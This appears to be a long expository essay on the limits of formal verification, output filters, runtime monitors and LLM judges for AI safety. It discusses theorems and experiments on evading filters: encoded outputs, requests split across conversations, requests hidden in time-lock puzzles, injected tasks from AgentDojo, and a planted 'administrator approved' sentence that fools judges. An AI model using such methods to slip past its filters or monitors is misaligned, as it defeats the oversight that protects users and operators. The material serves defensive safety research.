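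In an early 2025 comment on Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the founding paper was less than a year old, a defence that is weaker at the end of 2026. ARIA's change of direction makes a demonstration in a plant less likely soon, though it does not show that one would have failed.

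### When the model is wrong

In the most detailed critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, not the world. Dickson gives the example of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but the proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so removing every bug would leave about 80% of the risk.

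The objection applies to the tank too. A storm could raise the inflow above 3 cm per minute, or the drain could be blocked. Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is true whether it turns out to be 20 or 49. An engineer can often find such a limit for a plant. For example, the width of the inlet pipe and the highest pressure behind it determine the maximum inflow.

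Dickson also attributes to proponents the belief that proofs can effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé, who now works at ARIA, answers that the approach does not require such a guarantee, because the specification can contain probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such probabilistic limits. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write that violating a contract enforced by secure hardware would be "provably physically impossible".

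Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include doubt about the model. Suppose that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. A plan that is safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With steps of one minute and ε equal to one in a million, this gives 99.86% for a day but 59% for a year. The real figure may be higher, since an error in the model does not always cause an overflow. But the plant's engineers also have to justify their value of ε. To support one in a million with 95% confidence from observation alone, they would need about three million minutes without an error, or nearly six years.

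Hatfield-Dodds concludes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

Moving the problem is useful for a plant because evidence about the largest inflow, like the proof about the refund gate, remains valid when the company replaces its LLM. Some caution is still necessary, because a new LLM may run the plant in ways that the records don't cover.

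Dickson's question about whether the proof describes the actual machine has a similar answer. The plant's owner can inspect the valves and measure the drain, though this costs money and has to continue as parts wear out. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the system behind it. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem and suggests cryptographic methods that might help.

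### Biology and human behaviour

The objections are much stronger when no usable model exists. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one application, an AI that proves, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson argues that even predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so even if each were equally simple, simulating a body for one year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation.

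Omohundro says in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark never intended such a simulation. He would have a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would make only those. This is feasible, but it gives up most of the original ambition. The proof would show that the machine follows the list, as the shop's gate follows the cap, but the claim that the sequences are harmless would depend on the board's judgement. Researchers would also have to wait for approval before making anything new.

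Dickson also objects that nobody can measure the starting state of a body or brain in enough detail. Scientists at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and at that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on the state of human cells. They recommend inferring that state from data and allowing generously for what is unknown.

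Whether this works depends on how errors grow. In the tank, a gauge error of 2 cm adds 2 cm to every number on the list, however long the plan is. In a system where small differences double at every step, the margin after twenty steps would have to be about a million times the original error. The model could still be correct, but its range of outcomes would be too wide to prove anything useful. Incomplete measurements are therefore manageable in many industrial plants but remain a fundamental obstacle in parts of biology.

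Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to the claim that the world is too complex to model. An AI that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so they think sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because such an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way an action could cause harm. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can audit.

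AI could still help people build better models of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having LLMs write them as readable programs that experts can inspect. Dickson expects AI to speed up proofs but doubts that it will transform modelling before superintelligence arrives. Zheng and colleagues' design already uses AI to describe a vehicle's surroundings, but they warn that the link between such a model's concepts and physical observations is often incomplete in open environments.

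People are the hardest part to model. Allowing for everything a person might do works well when only their movement matters. A car's model can allow a pedestrian to run in any direction at up to a certain speed, and the car can still find a safe way to drive. But a commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a similarly cautious model of human psychology. A chatbot's reply could reach anyone, and Dickson points out that even a true statement can mislead when someone repeats it out of context. If the model allows a reader to do anything after reading a reply, every reply could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to block them all.

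## The case that no filter can bound what a text means

Many LLM systems produce only text. A chatbot answers a medical question, or the shop's assistant tells a customer the deadline for a claim. A check can then only sit between the model and the reader, and the rule it has to enforce usually concerns what the text means or what someone will do with it. Sceptics argue that no filter can enforce such rules exactly, and they have proved this for some rules.

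### An exact filter needs a decidable rule

Amer and colleagues treat a rule as a set B of forbidden texts. A filter is sound if it blocks every text in B, "permissive" if it passes every other text, and exact if it does both. A set is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly answers, for any text, whether the text belongs to the set. Their main theorem concerns a model that can produce any finite text:

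an exact filter for B exists ⇔ B is decidable.

One direction is easy. If an algorithm decides B, the filter can run it on each output and block the output when the answer is yes.

For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact filter. The filter may take the prompt into account, so it is only certain to be right about a text when it also receives a prompt that could have produced that text. To find out whether a text w is in B:

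1. List every combination of a prompt and a sequence of random choices, in a fixed order.
2. Run the model on each combination until it produces w. The search always ends, because the model can produce any text.
3. Give the filter w and the prompt that produced it. The filter blocks w exactly when w is in B.

These steps decide B, so if B is undecidable, no exact filter exists. The theorem also covers filters that are LLMs, since an LLM is an algorithm.

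A filter for an undecidable rule must also be wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of corrections. A filter that blocks every forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. Randomness does not help, because every randomised filter gets some text wrong at least half the time.

### Programs that may or may not do harm

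The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which asks whether a program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can always answer it. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a program stops when its input is its own text. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program p, runs H on it and does the opposite of what H predicts. When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it stops, and stops if H predicts that it loops forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

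Amer and colleagues use this result to show that a filter cannot exactly enforce the rule "never output a program that does something harmful when run". Suppose a coding assistant writes the following program, in which p is some other program:

```
run p on its own text and discard any output
delete every customer record
```

A program that runs another program, p, and then deletes the records will delete them only if p stops. A filter that classified every program of this form correctly would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. This holds even if the model can't produce every text, as long as it can write all of these programs. A filter could block every program that contains a delete command, but it would then also block the harmless ones, in which p never stops. The same argument, a version of Rice's theorem of 1953, applies to any rule that depends only on what programs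 do, if some programs obey it and others break it.

A simple machine can find every phrase on a banned list by reading a text once, one character at a time. It can also take some context into account, for example by banning "guaranteed" unless "by law" comes immediately after it. But the assistant can still promise a refund in words that are not on the list.

| Texts to block | Can an exact filter exist? | Reason |
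|---|---|---|
| Texts that contain a phrase on a list | Yes | The filter can find the phrases in a single reading |
| Programs that do harm within their first million steps | Yes | The filter can run each program in isolation for a million steps |
| Programs that ever do harm | No | The filter would solve the halting problem |
| False statements about adding whole numbers | Yes | A known algorithm decides all of them |
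| False statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | No | This follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem |

Most rules for chatbots concern people rather than programs. Amer and colleagues extend the proof to messages that lead a reader to do something harmful, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that this is not a theorem about persuasion. Their work also does not show that "never mislead a customer" is undecidable, because there is no set B for the theorem to apply to until someone specifies which texts mislead.

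Real models also have a limit on output length, and the theorem does not apply when the number of possible outputs is finite. An exact filter then exists, as a table with the correct verdict for each output. But even for short messages the table would be far too large to build, and no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length. Short programs can also be very hard to judge. For example, a program of a few lines can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete the records if it finds one. To classify that program, a filter would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which went unsolved for at least 280 years.

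### Readers who share a code

Whether a text gives away a secret can depend on who reads it, so the forbidden texts may not form a fixed set, as Amer and colleagues assume they do. For example, two people may have agreed that "Your parcel left on Tuesday" stands for a certain password, which nobody else would recognize. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues use this dependence on the reader to derive an impossibility result that also holds for outputs of limited length.

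The argument starts from a rule that a filter must block a disguised version of a forbidden text whenever the recipient can undo the disguise. Let p be any permitted text, y any forbidden text, and g a code that swaps the two and leaves every other text unchanged. If the model can follow an instruction to apply g, then p may be an innocent reply or y in disguise. The filter has no information about which codes the recipient knows, so it has to block p. Because p could be any permitted text, the filter must block everything if the rule forbids even one text.

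This is a very strict standard. By the same reasoning, a prison censor could never pass a letter, because any letter might be in code. In practice, someone usually has to tell the model which code to use, and a filter that checks the whole conversation may detect that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their result does not cover such filters, though they add that the instruction may itself be a program whose effect is hard to predict. They also assume that the model applies the code without mistakes. LLMs often made such mistakes in 2023, but the assumption is more realistic for models that can run programs.

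People can also combine several individually harmless answers into something the filter would have blocked. If they ask for the pieces in separate conversations, a filter that checks one answer at a time cannot detect the combination, just as a refund cap for each account does not stop someone with forty accounts. Glukhov and colleagues show that in the worst case any two permitted answers are enough, because a choice between them conveys one bit and a series of such choices can spell out any text.

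How much this matters depends partly on what the user already knows and how much information each answer can carry. Someone who wants to combine harmless pieces must already know how they fit together, so they may learn little from the model. Now suppose the shop's assistant can only choose from 500 replies that staff have read and approved. Each reply conveys at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, so it would take nearly 900 replies to pass on a text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each. A limit on messages per customer would keep such leaks small. Glukhov and colleagues discuss restricting a model to approved inputs and outputs, but note that this turns the model into a large lookup table.

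For systems that need free text, they recommend established security measures such as access control, which limits the data a model can reach. An assistant that never receives other customers' addresses cannot reveal them, even in encoded form.

### A filter with less computing power than the model

Even when the forbidden set is fixed and an exact filter exists, it may be far too slow to use. Companies want filters that add little cost or delay, so they usually choose ones much smaller than the model being filtered. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, and leading models are significantly larger. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that a filter can fail because it has less computing power than the model.

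Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of work to solve. In the best-known version, the creator chooses two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with a number r. To solve the puzzle, one squares r, divides by n, keeps the remainder, and repeats this t times. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n.

As far as anyone knows, a person who has only n and r must do all t squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. The creator can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11 and t = 10, the exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 60, so the creator needs two squarings instead of ten. For r = 2, both methods give 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the shortcut is still fast, but doing all t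 squarings takes a long time.

The theorem on input filters assumes that such puzzles exist. It also assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so that a puzzle can look like random noise. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but much of cryptography depends on similar ones. Ball and colleagues construct a model and a way to hide a harmful request in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has time to solve the puzzle that conceals the request, and then carries the request out. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one, so it must either let the request through or block innocent prompts as well.

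In the theorem, "much faster" means that the filter takes fewer than about tᵋ steps, where t is the number of steps the puzzle takes and ε is some constant below 1 that the proof does not specify. For a puzzle of 10¹² steps, the limit would be a million steps if ε were 0.5, but 63 billion, about a sixteenth of the total, if ε were 0.9. A filter a tenth as powerful as the model might therefore be too strong for the theorem to apply.

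The model in the proof is also unusual because it looks for a hidden puzzle in every prompt. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), the paper's earlier version, concedes that this behaviour may be contrived, but argues that an outsider who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model. It also argues that weaknesses which look artificial in theory have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case.

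The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a filter around a model from an untrusted source. If the model's maker shares a secret key with an attacker, a filter can fail even when it has more computing power than the model. The theorem is weaker evidence about a model that nobody designed to hide anything. But Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that researchers have since got past the filters of several commercial systems with a much simpler disguise. The gap in computing power therefore matters for ordinary models too.

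### Harm that appears only later

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter, because it can read the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in the text. Their theorem on outputs concerns harm that is hard to recognise in advance. They give the example of a cost-cutting plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

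Ball and colleagues represent harm with a measure that neither the model nor the filter can access. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the measure must be separate from the filter because a computable harm measure would itself be a filter. Ball and colleagues then construct a model and a harm measure that defeat every efficient filter, including filters with more computing power than the model.

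In this construction, however, the harm is whatever a hidden puzzle encodes, and the puzzle takes far longer to solve than an efficient filter can run. The theorem therefore shows that there are conceivable harms that no efficient filter can detect, but not that fraud or bad medical advice is among them. Ball and colleagues go further and write that, ultimately, the only way to judge how harmful an output is is to execute it in the world, but a pharmacist can often see that a recommended dose is dangerous without anyone taking it.

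They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They argue that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its architecture and weights, and that government auditors should have such access. The proofs show that no fast external filter works for every model, but not that every external filter fails for every model, although Quanta Magazine writes that the results should hold for any filter-based system. The proofs also do not show that resources equal to the model's would be enough.

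The 2025 version also criticises a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use a trustworthy AI, which only explains and predicts, to screen the actions of a less trustworthy one. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all if the guard has to be as capable. One answer is that judging an action can be easier than thinking of it, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Ball and colleagues' theorem on outputs shows that judging is not always easier, but it may be easier often enough to make such a guard useful.

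*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) instead proposes detecting harm from a model's internal states, since a filter that reads only text misses much of the available information. A disguise that hides a request from a text filter might not hide it inside the model, which has to decode the request before it can respond. But such a detector can still make wrong judgments. Glukhov and colleagues expected guarantees for these methods to be hard to establish, and Amer and colleagues caution that success on known cases does not show that a detector will catch unanticipated forms of deception.

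### Filters that usually work

A problem can be undecidable and still be easy in almost every case. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves this for one simple kind of computer, using a fast algorithm that correctly answers the halting problem for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs get larger. Most random programs for that computer fail obviously, by running off the end of its memory tape. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set "almost decidable" if its undecidable part lies in a negligible share of cases. The halting result shows that undecidability alone need not cause frequent errors, but it doesn't predict how often a filter would be wrong about real code, because people don't write programs at random.

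Amer and colleagues recall Fred Cohen's proof, published in 1987, that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus. Virus scanners have still been useful since then because they recognise many of the viruses people encounter.

Amer and colleagues also prove that their theorem sets no minimum on a filter's average error. Suppose a model's outputs follow a fixed probability distribution, and choose any small number δ. Some finite list of texts then accounts for more than 1 − δ of the outputs. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on this list never passes a forbidden text, and it blocks a permitted output with probability less than δ. Such a filter exists even when the rule is undecidable, but to build it, someone has to know which texts on the list are permitted. The shop's staff can check 500 standard replies. For free text, a list that covered 99% of outputs would probably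 be far too long to review.

Some experiments suggest that filters leave some harm that more computation does not remove. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested filters that draw several answers from a model and select the one with the lowest risk score. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a small Llama model gave harmful answers 42% of the time with one draw, 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a much larger Nemotron model, the figures were 24%, 12% and 9%.

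These results are weak evidence of a limit on filters in general. The filters had to choose one of the answers they drew, so if every answer was harmful, a harmful one got through. A filter that could refuse would have done better, and one that always refused would have let no harmful answers through. Dutt and colleagues also used keywords to decide which answers were harmful, and they say that the remaining rates are not definitive lower bounds.

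A low average error gives little protection against an attacker, who looks for exactly the texts that the filter gets wrong. Suppose attackers account for a share α of conversations, get a forbidden text past the filter with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ when they succeed. Amer and colleagues show that

expected loss per conversation ≥ ασλ.

If one conversation in 10,000 involves an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs the shop $50,000, the average loss is at least $2.50 per conversation. This is true even if the filter makes no mistakes with ordinary customers.

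A general guarantee would have to cover the attacker's texts too. If the rule is undecidable and the model can produce any text, a filter that passes every permitted text also passes infinitely many forbidden ones. A developer can correct each reported error, but any finite number of corrections leaves infinitely many errors. Blocking everything would stop every forbidden text, but no filter can do that and still pass every permitted one.

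For programs, a monitor can get around this by waiting until a program tries to delete the records and stopping it then. That doesn't work for a written reply, because a customer who reads that the deadline for a claim has passed may give up, and the shop's software then has no action to block.

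## Which rules can be checked exactly and which need a fallible judge

Sending an email is an action, so a gate can block it, but whether it should may depend on what the email means. Ray works with an assistant that sends email and moves money for a user under three rules, one of which depends on the meaning of the text.

| Rule | What the gate has to remember | Test on the next action | Who can evaluate the test |
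|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers to any one recipient stay within c per day | A total for each recipient and day | Total + amount ≤ c | Code |
| After the user revokes access, send nothing | Whether the user has revoked access | Access is still valid | Code |
| Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient | Nothing | The recipient is on the list, or the body contains no personal data | Code for the list, a judge for the body |

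All three rules are safety properties, because each violation happens at a specific action that nobody can undo. A gate can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule is a safety property, but the rule about personal data shows that this condition is not enough.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider studied monitors that follow a program's steps and end the program when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors are examples. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they must decide using only the steps so far. When a monitor ends a run that breaks the rule, it would also end every other run that starts the same way. If it never ends a permitted run, all of those runs must break the rule too. So every run that breaks the rule reaches a step after which no continuation could comply, which is the definition of a safety property.

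A monitor can enforce such a rule with very little memory. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states. In the first, the program may do anything, and reading a file moves the monitor to the second, which allows everything except sending. The same monitor enforces Ray's revocation rule if "the user revokes access" replaces "the program reads a file". Ray's gate blocks the email and lets the agent continue, while Schneider's monitor ends the program. Schneider shows that this difference does not change which rules a monitor can enforce.

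A monitor cannot enforce a real-time deadline, such as the hour allowed for confirming a payment, but it can enforce a rule that nobody waits more than ten program steps by ending the program.

### Holding actions back

A monitor with more power can enforce more rules. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) lets the monitor drop an action, insert one of its own, or do both. In one example, a system has an ordinary login and an authenticated one, and a rule requires users to authenticate. An ordinary login followed by an authenticated login has the same effect as the authenticated login alone.

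If a monitor that can only stop the program lets an ordinary login through, the user may never authenticate, but if it ends the program, it may stop a run that was about to comply. A monitor that can drop actions discards the ordinary login. If the authenticated login follows, the monitor lets it through, and the result is the same as if it had not interfered. If nothing follows, nobody has logged in. An edit automaton can both drop and insert actions, so it can hold back a payment and release it when the confirmation arrives.

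This works only if delaying or changing an action leaves the outcome of a permitted run the same. Ligatti and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, under which each action of a permitted run must take effect before the monitor checks the next one. If the program may attempt any sequence of actions, the monitor can then enforce only safety properties again, despite its extra powers. Suppose the actions so far break the rule, but a later action could repair the violation. The monitor has to change something now in case the program stops here, but if the program was going to make the repair, the monitor has altered a permitted run.

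The stricter standard suits interactive programs, including LLM agents, because they need the result of one action before they can choose the next. If a gate holds back a payment, the gate has no receipt to return, and the model may retry the payment or tell the customer that it failed. A developer can avoid this by splitting the tool into one call that prepares a payment and returns a reference number, and a second call that releases the money. The gate then allows the second call only after the confirmation, which turns the rule into a safety property.

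### Actions that nobody can recall

Ray's main theorem covers gates on actions that take effect at once and for good. The gate decides from the actions already carried out and the one the agent proposes. It may also consult a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a body contains personal data, and the theorem assumes that the answers are always right. A deterministic gate can then enforce a rule with no misses and no false blocks exactly when

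- the rule is a safety property, and
- a program with the gate's kind of memory can recognise every sequence of actions that has not yet broken it.

If both conditions hold, the gate is easy to build. The gate runs the recogniser on the actions so far and blocks the next action if it would break the rule. It therefore stops every forbidden sequence at its first bad action and never interferes with a permitted sequence, which contains no bad actions.

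For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then there is some forbidden run x that, after any number of steps, could still continue in a permitted way. If the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time, the gate has the same information at each step as it would in a permitted run that began with the same actions. It never blocks a permitted run, so it allows each action, and therefore the whole of x, although x is forbidden. A run in which a payment is never confirmed is one such x.

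The gate can also serve as the recogniser, because feeding it a sequence and seeing whether it blocks anything shows whether the sequence has broken the rule. Ray shows that replacing actions instead of blocking them, or making random choices, does not let a gate enforce any more rules.

Under this theorem, a gate could enforce the personal-data rule perfectly if some source always gave the right yes-or-no answer about the body. The theorem does not supply that source, so the whole difficulty of the rule lies in getting that answer.

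### A violation inside a text

Amer and colleagues prove a related theorem about monitors that may run any program and use any amount of memory. They start from a set of forbidden finite traces, in which a trace that has broken the rule stays forbidden whatever follows, so every rule they consider is already a safety property. Their result is that

an exact monitor exists ⇔ an algorithm can decide which traces are forbidden.

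If such an algorithm exists, the monitor runs it on the trace so far plus the next action. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can classify a trace by feeding its actions to the monitor one by one. The trace is permitted if the monitor allows every action and forbidden if it stops any of them. Because a trace is finite, this procedure always ends with an answer.

Whether a monitor can check a rule exactly depends on what counts as a violation. If the violation is an action from a fixed list, such as deleting a customer record, the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list. If the violation is delivering a forbidden text, the monitor has to classify the text before it is delivered. For any text w, the trace "write w, then deliver it" is forbidden exactly when w is, so an exact monitor would also have to classify texts exactly. If no algorithm can do that, no monitor can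 enforce the rule exactly.

Ray's cap and revocation rules concern numbers and events, while the rule about personal data concerns a delivered text. Nobody has proved that "contains personal data" is undecidable, because no one has defined precisely enough which texts it covers. A program can find every sixteen-digit number in an email, but not every description of a patient that the patient's neighbours would recognise.

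### Rule sets that may never forbid anything

An exact gate is of little use if its rule contains a mistake. For example, a rule mistakenly written to block a transfer only when the day's total is both below $400 and above $500 will never block anything. Ray proves that for a rich enough rule language, no program can find such errors in every rule set before the agent runs, even though each rule set is easy to enforce.

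The proof constructs a rule that runs a small program with two counters, which the program can increase, decrease and test for zero. Whenever the agent takes an action called "tick", the rule carries out one instruction, such as "add 1 to the first counter" or "if the second counter is zero, go to line 7; otherwise, subtract 1 from it and go to line 9". The rule forbids only the tick that would bring the program to its final line.

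Two counters are enough for any computation, although a slow one. A single counter can store several numbers, for example a, b and c as

2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ.

To add 1 to a, the program doubles one counter, using the other as scratch space. The rule forbids something exactly when the hidden program eventually stops, so an algorithm that could always determine whether a rule set ever forbids anything would solve the halting problem. Running the gate is much easier because it executes only one instruction per tick.

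Ray also describes a simpler language in which a checker can always find the answer. Its counters can only go up, and the counters for one recipient cannot affect those for another. Each numerical test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. The language can express both of Ray's exact rules, rate limits, and rules such as "log in before opening a file". A daily cap doesn't need to reset a counter, because each day starts a new one.

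To see why these limits help, take a cap of $500 in whole dollars. Once a recipient's total exceeds 500 it never comes back down, so the checker can treat all larger totals alike and store

min(total, 501).

That leaves 502 cases. The checker also needs to consider only one recipient, however many the assistant pays, because if a run breaks the cap for one person, that person's transfers alone would break it too. Searching every case may still take a long time for a large rule set, but it needs only a moderate amount of memory and always finishes.

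A small addition to the language can remove this property. If rules may compare two rising counters with each other, the difference between the counters can go down as well as up, and testing whether they are equal means testing whether that difference is zero. The rule "Total refunds may never exceed total sales" requires such a comparison. A checker may handle that one rule, but no checker can handle every rule set in a language that allows such comparisons freely.

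Amazon's rules about an agent's history lack the formal analysis available for ordinary Cedar rules. Ray's result suggests that developers could recover much of that analysis by limiting the history rules to caps, counts and simple flags.

### The arithmetic of a judge

A judge for the rule about personal data scores each proposed email on how likely it is to break the rule, and the gate blocks every email that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more emails that comply with the rule.

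As with the shop's judge, small error rates add up over a long task. If a judge misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through in 20 violating steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each step has only a 10% chance of being a violation, the figure falls to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. The lower figure would suit an assistant that occasionally makes mistakes, but one under an attacker's control might attempt a violation at every step.

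The chance of at least one miss in an episode is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step (the union bound), so an engineer can keep the risk for the whole episode at 5% by allowing 0.25% at each of the 20 steps. This is only slightly stricter than the 0.256% that would be enough if errors were independent. The union bound also holds however the errors depend on one another, which is useful because a judge that misses one email will probably miss a similar one.

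The engineer then has to show that the judge achieves 0.25%. Ray uses a method called conformal calibration. The judge scores n known violations, and the engineer sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores. If a new violation comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most

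1/(n + 1).

A 5% target needs at least 19 known violations, and a 0.25% target needs at least 399. With fewer examples, this method can only certify a threshold that blocks everything. Ray also proves a version that calibrates on whole episodes without dividing the target by 20, so as few as 19 recorded episodes could be enough. But these episodes must resemble the ones in deployment from start to finish, and such episodes are harder to collect than similar emails.

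### Twenty-three judges

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary user requests and 35 goals that an attacker might plant in an agent's data, all from the AgentDojo benchmark. The judges included small open models, commercial models and a dedicated safety classifier. Given one random attack and one random request, the judges ranked the attack as riskier between 66% and 86% of the time.

With a target miss rate of 5%, the calibrated threshold for every judge blocked everything. Ray used half of the violations for calibration, which gave 17 examples, and 17 examples can certify a miss rate of 1/18, or 5.6%, at best. Even an excellent judge would have had the same result, so the result reflects the amount of data rather than the quality of the judges.

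With a looser target of missing at most 10% of violations, the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% but blocked 78% of permitted requests. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8%, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that the model met the target.

Even these figures probably understate what a judge can do, because the judges saw only the instructions, without the surrounding conversation. Whether "send the report to this address" is a violation depends on who asked. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In one call of each pair, the instruction came from the user, and in the other, from a tool's output. A judge that reads only the call can do no better than chance, or 50%. When the input included the source, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 97%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

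On a hand-picked set of 60 tool calls, a better judge also caused far fewer false blocks. At a 10% target, the false-block rate was 58% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3% for one with 7 billion. The set is too small to show how often such a judge would interrupt real work. At a 5% target, every judge again blocked everything because there were too few examples. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably be better at separating violations from acceptable calls, but certifying a threshold would still require just as many violations.

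Calibration also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the judge. Ray added one 16-token sentence to the attack instructions, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. For 8 of the 11 judges in this test, the miss rate rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at every threshold, Ray shows that the risk for an episode of H steps with target δ is at most

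δ + Hη.

With δ at 5%, 20 steps and an η of 20 points, this comes to more than 100%, so the certificate guarantees nothing. The experiment used one fixed threshold, so it does not show that every threshold would fail. The cap does not have this weakness, because text in an email cannot change a running total in the gate's own records.

### Giving the judge less to decide

An engineer can often replace part of a judge's work with an exact rule. If code checks the recipient first, the judge only has to assess emails to people outside the approved list. If the assistant sends two such emails in an episode instead of twenty, a 5% target for the episode allows a miss rate of 2.5% per email instead of 0.25%.

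The engineer could also forbid all email to unapproved recipients. Every email that breaks the original rule breaks this one too, so the gate enforces the original rule without a judge, but it also blocks harmless emails. Schneider points out that this works for any stricter safety property, and that monitors said to prevent information leaks actually enforce a stricter rule of this kind. If labels record where each value came from, the gate can block only those emails to unapproved recipients whose bodies draw on customer records. This would stop a paraphrase of a record that a judge might miss, but it would also stop a summary with nothing personal in it.

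Where a rule still needs a judge, adding a second one may help. Suppose two judges each miss 5% of violations and the gate blocks an email if either objects. If their errors are independent, both miss a violation 0.05² = 0.25% of the time, which is the rate that the 20-step episode required. If they always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 5%. If each judge also falsely blocks 10% of permitted emails, the pair falsely blocks between 10% and 20% of them.

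The main question is therefore how independent the models' errors are, and models trained on similar data tend to fail on similar cases. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this for agents that manage cloud computers. Such an agent might fix a connection fault by opening a database to the whole internet, a change that is valid and within its permissions but plainly unsafe. A panel of models from different families reviews each change. The models have roles such as security auditor, and some roles have a veto. In tests on simulated changes, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel typically added 1.5 to 4 seconds.

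This is good evidence that diverse judges can catch many of one another's mistakes. But the results exclude ambiguous scenarios, where judges are most likely to disagree, and the paper states that it offers no mathematical guarantee that approved changes are safe. Ray's analysis also shows that no combination of judges can beat the best trade-off between misses and false blocks that their information allows. For example, adding judges won't help if the email and its context don't reveal whether a name belongs to a patient or a fictional character.

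### Whether one layer can be enough

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement can make an LLM agent safe. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer checks whether the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. The second uses sensor data to check whether the robot may operate in current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The third controls the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

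The argument compares runs that a check cannot distinguish. If two runs have the same plan but Room 15 is open in only one, a check that uses only the plan must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. If two runs have the same plan and the same open rooms, but a resident steps in front of the robot in only one, a check of the plan and the starting conditions cannot distinguish them either. This reasoning is sound and proves that no check carried out once, before the robot moves, can cover all three kinds of safety.

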